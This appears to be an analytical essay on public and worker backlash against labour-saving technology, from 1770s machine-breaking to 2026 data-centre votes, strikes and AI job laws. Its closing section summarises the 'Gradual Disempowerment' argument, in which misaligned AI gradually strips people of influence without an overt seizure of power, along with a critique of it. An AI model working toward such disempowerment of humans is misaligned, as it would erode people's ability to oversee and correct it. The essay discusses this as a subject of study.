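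Dubbing exposes a weakness in rules that depend on consent. The 2026 contract lets an American actor refuse to have a replica speak German, but if the actor agrees, the German voice actor who would have recorded the part loses the job and has no say under that contract. Public anger can sometimes protect dubbing actors when the contract can't. In late 2025 Amazon put AI-made English dubs on several Japanese animated titles, then withdrew some within days, after viewers and voice actors complained.

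The same problem arose in video games in May 2025, when *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader that talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's consent. SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the federal labour board, arguing that the company behind the game had replaced the work of living performers without bargaining. The family's consent did not protect the actors who might otherwise have imitated Jones.

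Video game performers were already on strike by then, having walked out against the major game companies in July 2024. AI was the main unresolved issue, so this was a purer test of a strike over AI than either of the 2023 strikes. It lasted almost eleven months. Performers had less power to stop production than film actors have, because games take years to make, many of those in progress were exempt from the strike, and a studio can work on much of a game before it needs voices.

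The union put pressure on the large companies by offering their smaller competitors separate terms. By the spring of 2025, more than nine months into the strike, SAG-AFTRA said it had signed over 195 games to interim or independent agreements. It suspended the strike that June, and members approved the contract in July with about 95% in favour. Pay rose immediately by 15.17%, which equals the film actors' three annual rises compounded. The companies agreed to consent and disclosure rules for replicas, and performers can withdraw their consent to the creation of new material during a strike.

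## The backlash against AI up to late 2026

Since the Hollywood strikes, most American opposition to AI has been directed at data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. The people who fight them talk mainly about power bills and water. Unlike the threshing machines of 1830, which stood in the same parishes as the labourers they replaced, data centres can be far from the workers who lose work to AI. AI running in a data centre in Ohio can take work from a bookkeeper in Manchester, who has no say in whether the centre is built.

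### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In late September 2026, 64% of adults said so in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 63%, for 17–23 February, with 16% not sure. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 71% gave that answer to a similar question.

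Concern about AI has hardly changed in a year. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people between 22 and 28 June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier, 50% had been more concerned, a difference within the margin of error.

Fear for jobs is widespread. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs, and CBS News (2026) found in mid-May that a majority did. In the September poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, could picture self-driving trucks running on his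 interstate around the clock. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, which leaves many worried people with no obvious party to turn to.

### Data centres

Local opposition has blocked or delayed many data centres. *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts at least 75 such projects between January and March, roughly as many as in all of 2025. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports 833 opposition groups across 49 states. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the spring. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) provide separate counts for later months.

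| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| TechSpot | April–June | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| McLaren | July–September | Planned investment halted | About $64 billion |
| Heatmap | January to early October | Cancelled projects | More than $260 billion |

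These counts overlap and use different definitions, so they should not be added together. They probably also overstate how much computing capacity the opposition has prevented. A delayed project may open only a few months late, and developers often consider several sites for a single building. Some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway for lack of power, tenants or money.

However, nobody counts the projects that developers never propose because they expect a fight, and their number is probably growing. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments restricting data centres before anyone has applied to build one. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria early in the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a ban. New York has since started what its governor calls the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large)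 data centres, and Cleveland has paused new standalone data centres.

The largest estimate of lost capacity is a forecast by the bank Goldman Sachs. The day after the November elections, it warned investors of short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, as Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. The effect on total capacity would be smaller, because the 45% applies only to growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country has 100 units of capacity and would have had 140 a year later. If moratoria stop 45% of the new building for that year, the country ends the year with 122 units, 13% less than it would have had. If growth then returns to 40% a year, capacity reaches 140 about five months late.

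Losing five months' worth of computing would prevent less than five months' worth of displacement. Scarcity raises the price of computing, and people first drop the uses worth least to them. A firm that saves a salary by using an AI system can pay much more for computing before the saving disappears, while someone making joke pictures for free has no saving to cover a higher price. Companies can also build elsewhere or use existing buildings. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* appears beside a headline about Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, refitting old telephone buildings to get around the opposition.

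Ireland has more experience with such a pause. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for about four years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin because it feared shortages. In December 2025 the energy regulator reopened the grid to data centres with enough generation or storage of their own to cover their demand. The pause delayed construction, but Irish companies could still replace staff with AI systems that ran in other countries.

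### The 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement.

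More than half of the measures were in Ohio. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua, Urbana and three other towns banned them outright. The Florida city of Edgewater wrote a ban into its charter. Some of the other votes were only advisory, and a ban has no effect in a town where nobody wanted to build. Even so, the cause won 40 of the 41 votes and had support in both parties. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

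AI's effect on the congressional elections is much less clear. Democrats won both houses, by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, according to the early count in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm calls AI a newly prominent issue and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews beat a sitting senator whom her advertisements called "Data Center Darline". The headline of Curi (2026), *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, makes a strong claim for AI's influence, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over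 data centres with helping Democrats.

Hashim disagrees. He writes that AI played a role but does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters, probably because they asked different questions. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the exit polling as proof of its title. A voter who has to name one main issue says "prices", but may well call data centres a major factor when asked about them separately, because of their effect on electricity bills. The 56% therefore measures how many voters cared about the issue, while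 the 1% is closer to the share who would have voted differently without it.

The results for individual candidates are inconclusive. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters". Republicans in Congress tended to support data centres, though, so heavy losses for the party were bound to include many boosters. Campaign groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, and all 11 candidates targeted by two groups that opposed the industry lost. That record is also hard to interpret, because a landslide makes any group that targeted the losing side look effective. Greg Abbott of Texas lost and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania won, although both governors had grown more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached.

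The election may do more to protect state restrictions on AI than to produce federal ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans for a federal law to override state rules on AI. State restrictions, including the few that protect jobs, are therefore safer than they were in October. New federal restrictions would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

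### Laws that keep a person in the job

Legislatures have reserved few tasks for people, mostly those where a machine's mistake could injure someone. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions, and a violation can bring a $10,000 penalty. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork. In California, a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another qualified professional, not an algorithm alone, makes the decision.

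Both laws protect some professional work, but their sponsors argued for them as protection for patients. They have probably had little effect on displacement so far. A lonely person in Illinois can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot, and an insurer can still use software for every step before the final refusal, so one doctor can handle many more cases.

Lawmakers have argued more openly about jobs in driving than in any other occupation. The Teamsters, the main American drivers' union, twice got a bill through California's legislature that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and 2024. Drivers had more success in New York, where in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City after drivers' groups objected and too few legislators supported it. This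 is among the clearest recent cases of threatened workers helping to delay a machine that was ready to use. The delay may not last, since the governor could try again with a friendlier legislature, and robotaxis kept spreading in other states.

China has protected workers through its ordinary employment law. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. Chinese employers can end a contract when circumstances change unforeseeably, but the arbitrators ruled that adopting AI did not qualify because it was the company's own business decision. The dismissal was therefore illegal. Employers can still automate a job, but they must first offer the worker retraining, another post or compensation. The ruling makes dismissals more expensive but does not help graduates whom companies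 no longer hire because the work is automated.

### Dockworkers, drivers, nurses and bank staff

Outside entertainment, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have the strongest contract against automation. About 45,000 of them struck for three days in October 2024, and union members approved a six-year contract in February 2025. It keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may add partly automated cranes, but they must add at least one worker for each.

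The contract runs until September 2030, so it should postpone full automation at those ports by several years. How many jobs that saves depends on whether employers would otherwise have automated, and they had less reason to than the dispute suggested. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automated cranes, like the threshing machine in southern England, may have offered employers so little gain that a determined workforce could keep them out.

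A union contract protects only the work it mentions. The Teamsters' 2023 agreement with UPS requires the parcel company to bargain before using drones or driverless vehicles. UPS still cut about 48,000 positions in 2025, mainly because it was carrying fewer parcels for Amazon, but also because it closed older depots and moved sorting into automated ones. Las Vegas hotel workers settled for something closer to compensation in 2023. They get advance notice of new technology and, if they lose their job to it, severance pay of $2,000 for each year worked.

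Nearly 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in January 2026, and their union announced AI safeguards among its gains. Staffing, health benefits and violence against nurses were bigger issues, so the strike doesn't show how hard nurses would fight over AI alone.

In Australia, a union got an AI layoff reversed within weeks. The Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the employment tribunal, where it emerged that calls were rising and managers were answering phones. The bank apologised and let the staff stay. The union exposed the mistake, but it won because the bot could not yet do the work, and its case would have been much weaker against a better bot.

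South Korea may see a harder test. Hyundai plans to put humanoid robots into its factory in Georgia, USA, from 2028. In January 2026 its Korean union said it would not allow any robots into its members' workplaces without an agreement. The union is strong enough in South Korea to make that threat credible, but it has no contract in Georgia.

Few workers have even this much protection. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, and office staff, whose work AI can already largely do, are among the least unionised.

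### Refusal and violence

Most people who dislike AI still use it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who used it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November 2025, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults used chatbots every day, even though more people expected AI to harm them than to help them.

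Boycotts have achieved little. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo said it would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry users announced that they were deleting the app. Duolingo toned down its publicity but kept the policy. It reported growth near the bottom of its forecast for that quarter, but still had about 40% more daily users than a year before. Customers have more influence when they can see or hear the replacement, as with the AI-generated English dubs of Japanese animation that Amazon withdrew, but customers of a bank or an insurer cannot tell how many clerks it has stopped employing.

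Attacks on machines have been scattered. Crowds burned a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco in February 2024 and several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. Waymo briefly suspended its service in downtown Los Angeles. The crowds there seem to have burned the cars because they were convenient targets.

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to prosecutors, the man they charged had written about AI wiping out humanity. The same month someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Neither attack has been linked to job losses, and neither visibly slowed AI companies or the construction of data centres.

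### Four grievances with different remedies

People join the backlash for reasons that call for different remedies, and most of those remedies would save no jobs.

| Grievance | What it has produced | What could satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power bills, water, noise and land | Local bans, moratoria, cancelled projects | Data centres that pay for their own power, or sites elsewhere |
| Children's safety | Campaign promises and new rules for chatbots | Age checks and limits on what chatbots may say |
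| Catastrophic risk | Calls for outside testing and slower development | Proof that the systems are safe, or a pause until there is |
| Lost work | Dockworkers' contract, blocked robotaxis | Keeping the jobs, or replacing the income |

The local votes belong mainly in the top row. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Ireland's new rules show how a government can address such objections and then let construction resume.

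Worry about jobs may still lie behind some of these votes. Persily thinks that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the data centres. Members of Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", which is a complaint of sorts about the jobs that data centres don't create. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan worry about going into debt to learn a trade that AI might then take over. They can vote against a data centre, but no ballot measure lets them decide whether an employer may buy software.

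Opposition to AI over catastrophic risk could slow job displacement as a side effect. If governments required long testing before companies released stronger models, the jobs those models could do would last longer. Some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but Trump has resisted, arguing that China would gain. Even then, employers could still replace people with existing models.

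### Whether anything has slowed

Use of AI at work was still rising fast when the opposition took off. NORC found that the share of people using it daily in their jobs rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, while the share who never did fell from 58% to 45%. The backlash has not clearly reduced investment either. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that, after the election, analysts still expected capital spending on AI to remain robust in 2027. Use or investment might have grown faster without the backlash, but if so, the difference is too small to detect in the totals.

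The evidence on lost jobs is patchier than the polls might suggest. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used payroll records to follow people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to that of less exposed workers, while employment among older people in the same occupations held steady. In March 2026 economists at the AI company Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but they did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. The models have become far more capable since then, so these studies may understate the effect.

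Announced layoffs suggest larger job losses from AI, but companies can have their own reasons for blaming it. The payments company Block cut more than 4,000 jobs in February 2026, nearly half its staff, and its chief executive credited AI. But a company that hired too many people in good years would rather talk about AI than about its own mistake. Mamo said rules on AI layoffs would be hard to enforce partly because someone would have to establish that AI was the cause.

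If the early damage falls mostly on hiring, much of the existing protection doesn't reach the people harmed. The Beijing ruling, the Las Vegas severance pay and the Australian bank's reversal all helped people who already had jobs. A company that wants fewer bookkeepers can avoid such fights by not replacing those who leave. The people it would have hired don't know that they lost a job, and they have no union, no contract and no former employer to take to a tribunal.

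## What separated the reactions that slowed displacement from those that did not

The delay column covers the time before the reaction took effect, and the last column rates the estimate of how much the reaction postponed.

| Work at risk | Who reacted | Delay | What the reaction postponed, and for how long | What people won instead | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-spinning in Somerset, 1776 | Crowds in the cloth towns | Under a year | Jennies, about 10 years | Nothing known | Medium |
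| Hand-spinning in France, 1789 | Urban crowds | A few years | Spinning machines, 10 years at most | Nothing known | Fair for Troyes, low for France |
| Cloth-dressing in the West of England, 1802 | Shearmen's union | Months | Gig mills and shearing frames, from several years to 13 | Nothing lasting | Medium |
| Skilled knitting in the Midlands, 1811 | Framework knitters | Unknown | Some cheap "cut-up" work, for an unknown time | Seven months at the old rates | Low |
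| Cloth-dressing in Yorkshire, 1812 | Croppers | About 3 years | Frames in small workshops, perhaps a year or two | Nothing | Low |
| Handloom weaving in Lancashire, 1812 and 1826 | Weavers | About a year | One mill's looms, with no lasting effect on the national total | Nothing | High |
| Winter threshing, 1830 | Farm labourers | Up to 40 years | Threshing machines, 5 to 10 years in many districts | Some wage rises, allotments | Medium |
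| American factory work, 1990s to 2010s | Voters | About 17 years | Almost nothing | A little retraining aid | Fairly high for the 2018–19 tariffs |
| Film and television writing and acting, 2023 | Two unions | Under a year | Probably little so far | Higher pay, consent rules, minimum staffs | Low |
| American dock work, 2024 | Dockworkers' union | None, as the union acted in advance | Full automation until 2030, if the ports wanted it | A worker for each new crane | Low |
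| Work exposed to AI, up to late 2026 | Residents, voters, some unions | About 3 years | Some data centres, often by months, with no visible saving of jobs | Local bans, a few job rules | Low |

None of the reactions in the table kept a machine out permanently. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* points out that very few groups of workers have ever blocked a technology entirely in the long run. But permanent exclusion is a very demanding test. Four of the reactions may have delayed displacement by five to thirteen years, which is a large part of a working life.

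### The size of the saving

Backlash should more easily deter people from buying machines that would save them little, and several cases fit. Southern English farmers, French textile firms and American ports all stood to gain doubtful benefits from the machines. The American tariffs aren't a fair test, because most of the jobs had gone before the tariffs began.

The early history of printing also fits this pattern. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) describes how the scribes' guilds opposed the printing press in the 1460s but could not hold out for long against something so useful. The printers then formed their own guilds, which froze printing technology until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts. Haas's press improved on a machine that already worked,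 so the world lost much less by waiting for it than it would have by waiting for the original press.

A machine's profitability does not by itself explain whether resistance slowed its spread. Crowds in Somerset kept the spinning jenny out for about ten years, even though Yorkshire was already using it profitably. In the 1820s, the power loom had only a modest advantage on plain cloth because handloom weavers kept accepting lower pay, yet the weavers' attacks did not affect its spread.

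### Whether the work could move

Resistance usually achieved less where the work could move. Farmers could not easily send a harvest to another county for threshing, and ports have to stay on the coast. But when the Yorkshire croppers frightened the owners of small workshops, the fortified mills a few miles away went on finishing cloth. Washing-machine makers twice avoided American duties by moving production to other countries.

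*Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2017) offers a general theory of when craft guilds resisted new methods. A guild controlled production only in its own city, so it could refuse a new method and keep its customers only if rival cities were far away. When rivals were close, refusing meant losing sales, and the lower price that the new method allowed could attract so many new customers that members had less reason to object. The paper argues that industrialisation therefore required competition between cities as well as a large market, and that stronger competition between cities helps to explain why England industrialised so long before China.

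Long-lived bans in places with many rival cities nearby would count against the theory, and Mokyr's article contains two possible examples. One is the Basel press. The other is an improved lathe that a Nuremberg coppersmith invented in 1561. The city council made him promise not to sell it outside his craft, then threatened to imprison anyone who did. Both cities had plenty of competitors nearby. Two anecdotes can't refute a theory about averages, but together with Somerset, which kept resisting the jenny while competing with Yorkshire, they suggest that competition can take a long time to overcome resistance.

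### Other jobs, and whether employers still needed the workers

The availability of other work is a better predictor of whether workers resist than of whether they succeed. Lancashire's hand-spinners soon found work in the growing cotton industry and stopped resisting the small jennies. Threshers had no other work in winter, and they fought hard and won years of delay. But the croppers and handloom weavers also had few alternatives after 1815, and they lost.

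Mokyr expects the fiercest resistance from people whose skills are valuable and specific to the threatened trade, because they have the most to lose. This describes the shearmen and croppers well, but not the threshers, whose exhausting work with a flail required no rare skill. The threshers stood to lose half a winter's income, which may have been reason enough to resist for a family with no savings.

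Reactions tended to slow displacement when employers still needed the workers, who could then hurt them without touching the machine. A studio can't finish a film without its lead actor, and a farmer who had put his threshers out of work in January would want the same men back for the harvest. Americans whose factories closed had no employer left to strike against. Most cases in the table fit this pattern, but the Midlands knitters do not. The stocking frame was useless without them, but their gains soon ended because, unlike Hollywood's unions, they could not bind the whole trade to an agreement.

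### Whose side the authorities took

Mokyr argues that Britain industrialised early because its government consistently sided with innovators, not because its workers resisted less. He contrasts this with a case in which the law favoured workers. Parliament banned the gig mill in 1551, and he believes the ban held until the last decades of the eighteenth century. That would be more than two hundred years, far longer than any delay in the table. The evidence is thin, however, since gig mills may rarely appear in the records because few clothiers wanted them.

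The Swing riots are a serious problem for this condition. The courts punished the rioters severely, but farmers still left their threshing machines idle, sometimes on their landlords' orders. The trade war presents the opposite problem. The American government sided with the displaced workers by imposing tariffs on most Chinese goods, but hardly any jobs came back.

A better condition is whether the authorities could protect the machine at no cost to its owner. Soldiers could do that for a stone mill at Rawfolds, but not for a wooden barn in Kent. This condition fits the English cases, though it's easy to find one that fits when the results are already known.

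Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, explains why resistance so often turns to governments in the first place. People who like a new machine can buy it. People who dislike it can only refuse to buy it, which does nothing to stop anyone else. Opponents therefore try to move the decision to a place where they can vote no. In simplified notation, Mokyr writes a society's rule for accepting or rejecting a technology as

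*G* = α*M* + β*D* + (1 − α − β)*V*

Here *M* is the market outcome, *D* is the decision of a smaller body with the power to decide, and *V* is the result of a popular vote. The smaller body might be a parliament, a court, a panel of experts or even a violent mob. The weights α and β can stand for the share of decisions that each route settles. When an Ohio town votes on data centres, it moves that decision from *M* to *V*. In Mokyr's view, much of the political struggle over technology is about these weights.

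The formula describes what people are fighting over, but it doesn't predict who will win, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, a farmer who put away his threshing machine in 1830 because he feared arson was making a private business decision, so his choice could be attributed to either the market or the mob.

Once a decision becomes political, the number of people on each side should matter, but researchers disagree about how. Mokyr, following the economist Mancur Olson, expects a small group with a lot to lose to organise better than millions of consumers who each gain a little. The washing-machine tariff fits this view, since scattered buyers paid heavily for a small number of jobs. Transformer argues instead that the Luddites lost because far more people stood to gain from the machines. The Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, in a country with as many as a million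 textile workers. Perhaps a small group does best when the public isn't paying attention, as with most tariffs, and worst when it forces the whole country to take sides.

### Why rulers might block a machine themselves

Mokyr's 1992 argument is mainly about groups defending their incomes. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) doubt that lost income is the main obstacle. They argue that a group powerful enough to block a technology could usually allow it and use that power to take a share of the gains. The group has a reason to block the technology only if it would take away that power, because whoever takes over can't credibly promise to compensate the group afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

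Invented numbers show how it works. A ruler collects 100 a year, and a new technology would raise that to 120. What the ruler can expect next year is the income multiplied by the chance of still being in power:

- A secure ruler has a 99% chance of surviving without the technology and 97% with it. Blocking is worth 99 and adopting is worth about 116, so the ruler adopts.
- A fairly secure ruler has a 90% chance without it and 70% with it. Blocking is worth 90 and adopting 84, so the ruler blocks.
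- A ruler with strong rivals has a 30% chance without it and 40% with it, because the public will replace anyone who falls behind. Blocking is worth 30 and adopting 48, so the ruler adopts.

Elites are most likely to block industry when they are neither secure in power nor facing strong political competition. Acemoglu and Robinson place nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary in this group. British and German aristocrats were secure enough to accept industry, and American politicians faced too much competition to refuse it. A foreign threat can also lead elites to accept industry, as it did in Russia after its defeat in the Crimean War. Acemoglu and Robinson's best evidence against explaining resistance by lost income is that British landowners kept supporting industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land.

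A secure ruler who blocked useful machines anyway would count against this theory, but it is hard to judge who was secure without looking at what they did. In 1812 British ministers thought they were close to an insurrection, yet they sent troops to defend the machines. That fits the theory only if the ruling class was safer than its ministers believed. The recent tariffs also fit the theory poorly. Intense competition should make American politicians welcome whatever raises output, but Trump gained votes by taxing imports that saved buyers money.

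Frey (2019), in *The Technology Trap*, puts more weight on rulers' fear of displaced workers. As FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* summarises his argument, rulers before the Industrial Revolution usually sided with the guilds and banned machines that replaced workers, because they feared upheaval. The trap is that a society that keeps the peace this way stays poor. Britain got out when a new commercial class became powerful enough to change the government's priorities.

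Austria is cited as an example of both theories. Early in the nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology. If he was mainly worried about displaced craftsmen, his government should have objected much less to railways, which needed many builders and put few craftsmen out of work. But the historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, wrote that the Austrian state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". That sounds more like fear of losing power. Events in Troyes support Frey's theory instead, since the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning the day after a crowd killed the mayor.

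Frey's theory has two other weak points. Poor societies stayed poor for many reasons, as FEPS concedes, so a history of bans doesn't show how much growth the bans prevented. The online essay *Book review* also questions his distinction between technologies that replace workers and those that make them more productive. A machine that replaces workers in one industry lowers that industry's prices, which lets other industries expand and hire, so it may take decades to tell which kind of technology it is. This is a good objection to using the distinction for forecasts, but it weakens the historical account less, because an emperor deciding whether to ban a loom only needed to know who might soon protest, not how the loom would affect employment in the long run.

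### How much so few cases can prove

The table's eleven rows are better counted as about five independent cases. The knitters, croppers and weavers of 1812, for example, faced the same slump and the same government.

With only five cases, a condition can match most of the outcomes by chance. Suppose each case either slowed displacement or didn't, and a condition with no influence has a one-half chance of matching each outcome. It will match at least four of the five about 19% of the time. If someone tries five such conditions, the chance that at least one matches that many is about 65%.

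In threshing, nearly everything favoured the labourers at once. The machine saved little, the work couldn't be moved elsewhere, farmers needed the men at harvest, and barns burned easily, so nobody can tell from this case alone which advantage mattered most. The table leaves out most of the trades where a machine arrived and nobody fought it, because those losses left few records.

The size of the saving and the workers' continued usefulness are the factors most likely to have mattered, because there is a clear reason why each would affect the outcome and they fit more of the cases than other factors do. Neither is reliable enough to predict a new case with much confidence.

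### Strikes that brought the machine sooner

Workers can also be so necessary that an employer pays someone to invent a way to do without them. The best-known example is the self-acting mule. A spinning mule had a carriage of spindles that drew out and twisted the cotton as it rolled away from the frame, then wound up the thread as it rolled back. On the hand mule, a skilled man controlled the winding by strength and judgement, and a mill could do little without him. During a spinners' strike, employers commissioned Richard Roberts's self-acting mule, which did the winding automatically.

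The economic historian Kristine Bruland argued in 1982, from this and two other cases, that industrial conflict had steered invention. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) collects more examples. When his boilermakers struck in 1837, the engineer William Fairbairn decided "to do without them" and turned to a riveting machine. One writer claimed in 1834 that a strike had led to a wool-combing machine that "wholly superseded" the strikers. The claim was premature at best, since Bradford still had thousands of hand combers in the 1840s. Employers and their allies liked telling such stories to warn workers not to strike.

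Aurich and Dittmar gathered more than 500 strike reports from *The Times* between 1790 and 1849 and compared them with English patents in the same industry and year. Each additional report was associated with 1.2% more patents across all industries and 2.3% more in textiles. Because a boom can encourage both strikes and inventions, they also allowed for wages and output, and the results hardly changed.

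The legalisation of unions in 1824 offers another test of how strikes affected invention. Parliament acted at the urging of a few reformers, who expected unions to wither once nobody was persecuting them, but strikes increased. After legalisation, each strike report in textiles was associated with a further 7.6% rise in patents, or about four more in a year that would otherwise have produced 50. Inventors also turned towards machines for jobs whose workers had not had unions, and the relative pay of women and less skilled workers in the mills rose. Strikes were associated with more good-quality patents but not with more in the top 5%, so they seem to have prompted solid improvements more than breakthroughs.

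A patent displaces workers only once a firm uses it, and Aurich and Dittmar note that this often took a long time. Their figures are good evidence that strikes encouraged invention, but much weaker evidence that strikes led to job losses.

There seems to be no reliable count of the spinners the self-acting mule displaced. Pay on the hand mule fell after 1825, and men on the self-acting version earned less than hand spinners had. But the early self-acting mules worked best on coarser yarn, so hand mules survived in fine spinning for decades. Although the new machines made spinning cheaper, mills kept skilled men in charge of them. These "minders" supervised their own assistants, and by the end of the century they had one of the strongest unions in Britain.

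The machine would probably have come without the strike. Inventors had been trying to automate the mule for years, though an observer wrote in 1836 that they tried hardest when a strike was under way or threatened. The harm the strike did to workers therefore depends on how many years earlier it brought the machine, which nobody knows. If a strike makes 1,000 jobs disappear five years early, workers lose 5,000 job-years, which would cancel more than half the gain from the ten-year halt in the earlier example.

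No working machine existed yet, so the spinners were striking over pay. A strike may be most likely to backfire at this stage, because it shows employers how much they depend on a group of workers, while nothing in the settlement stops them from looking for a replacement. The American dockworkers avoided that mistake by bargaining over the cranes as well as their wages.

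## Whether the loop would still work as AI replaces people

In the earlier cases, backlash tended to work when employers still needed the people who were losing work. If AI ends that need, it could weaken the backlash as well as take the jobs.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because none of them could run without people. Firms needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas lasted only if the people who held them stayed alive and productive. That need gave ordinary people some influence even where they had few rights. Once AI can fill those roles better, an institution can thrive while the people around it do badly.

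This could happen without any AI system seizing power. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* connects the argument to a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI with the wrong goals leads to humanity "going out with a whimper".

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares this future with states that live off oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens, and the same would be true of one that taxed AI instead of wages. The paper goes too far in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman, as well as Venezuela, live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on jobs and subsidies for its citizens, who still have little say in how it is run. This illustrates disempowerment better than poverty would, because it shows that people can have an income without influence. Norway was already a democracy when it found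 oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass such a tax before governments stop depending on workers.

Kulveit and his co-authors asked whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They think resistance in one area would meet pressure from the others. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of their growing wealth on changing policy and public opinion. Managers and officials who insisted on keeping people would lose out to rivals who didn't.

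*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, so Jedlička thinks people are unlikely to slide smoothly into powerlessness, at least without serious attempts at revolt. He adds that the paper he criticises deals with conflict only in passing and assumes that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution.

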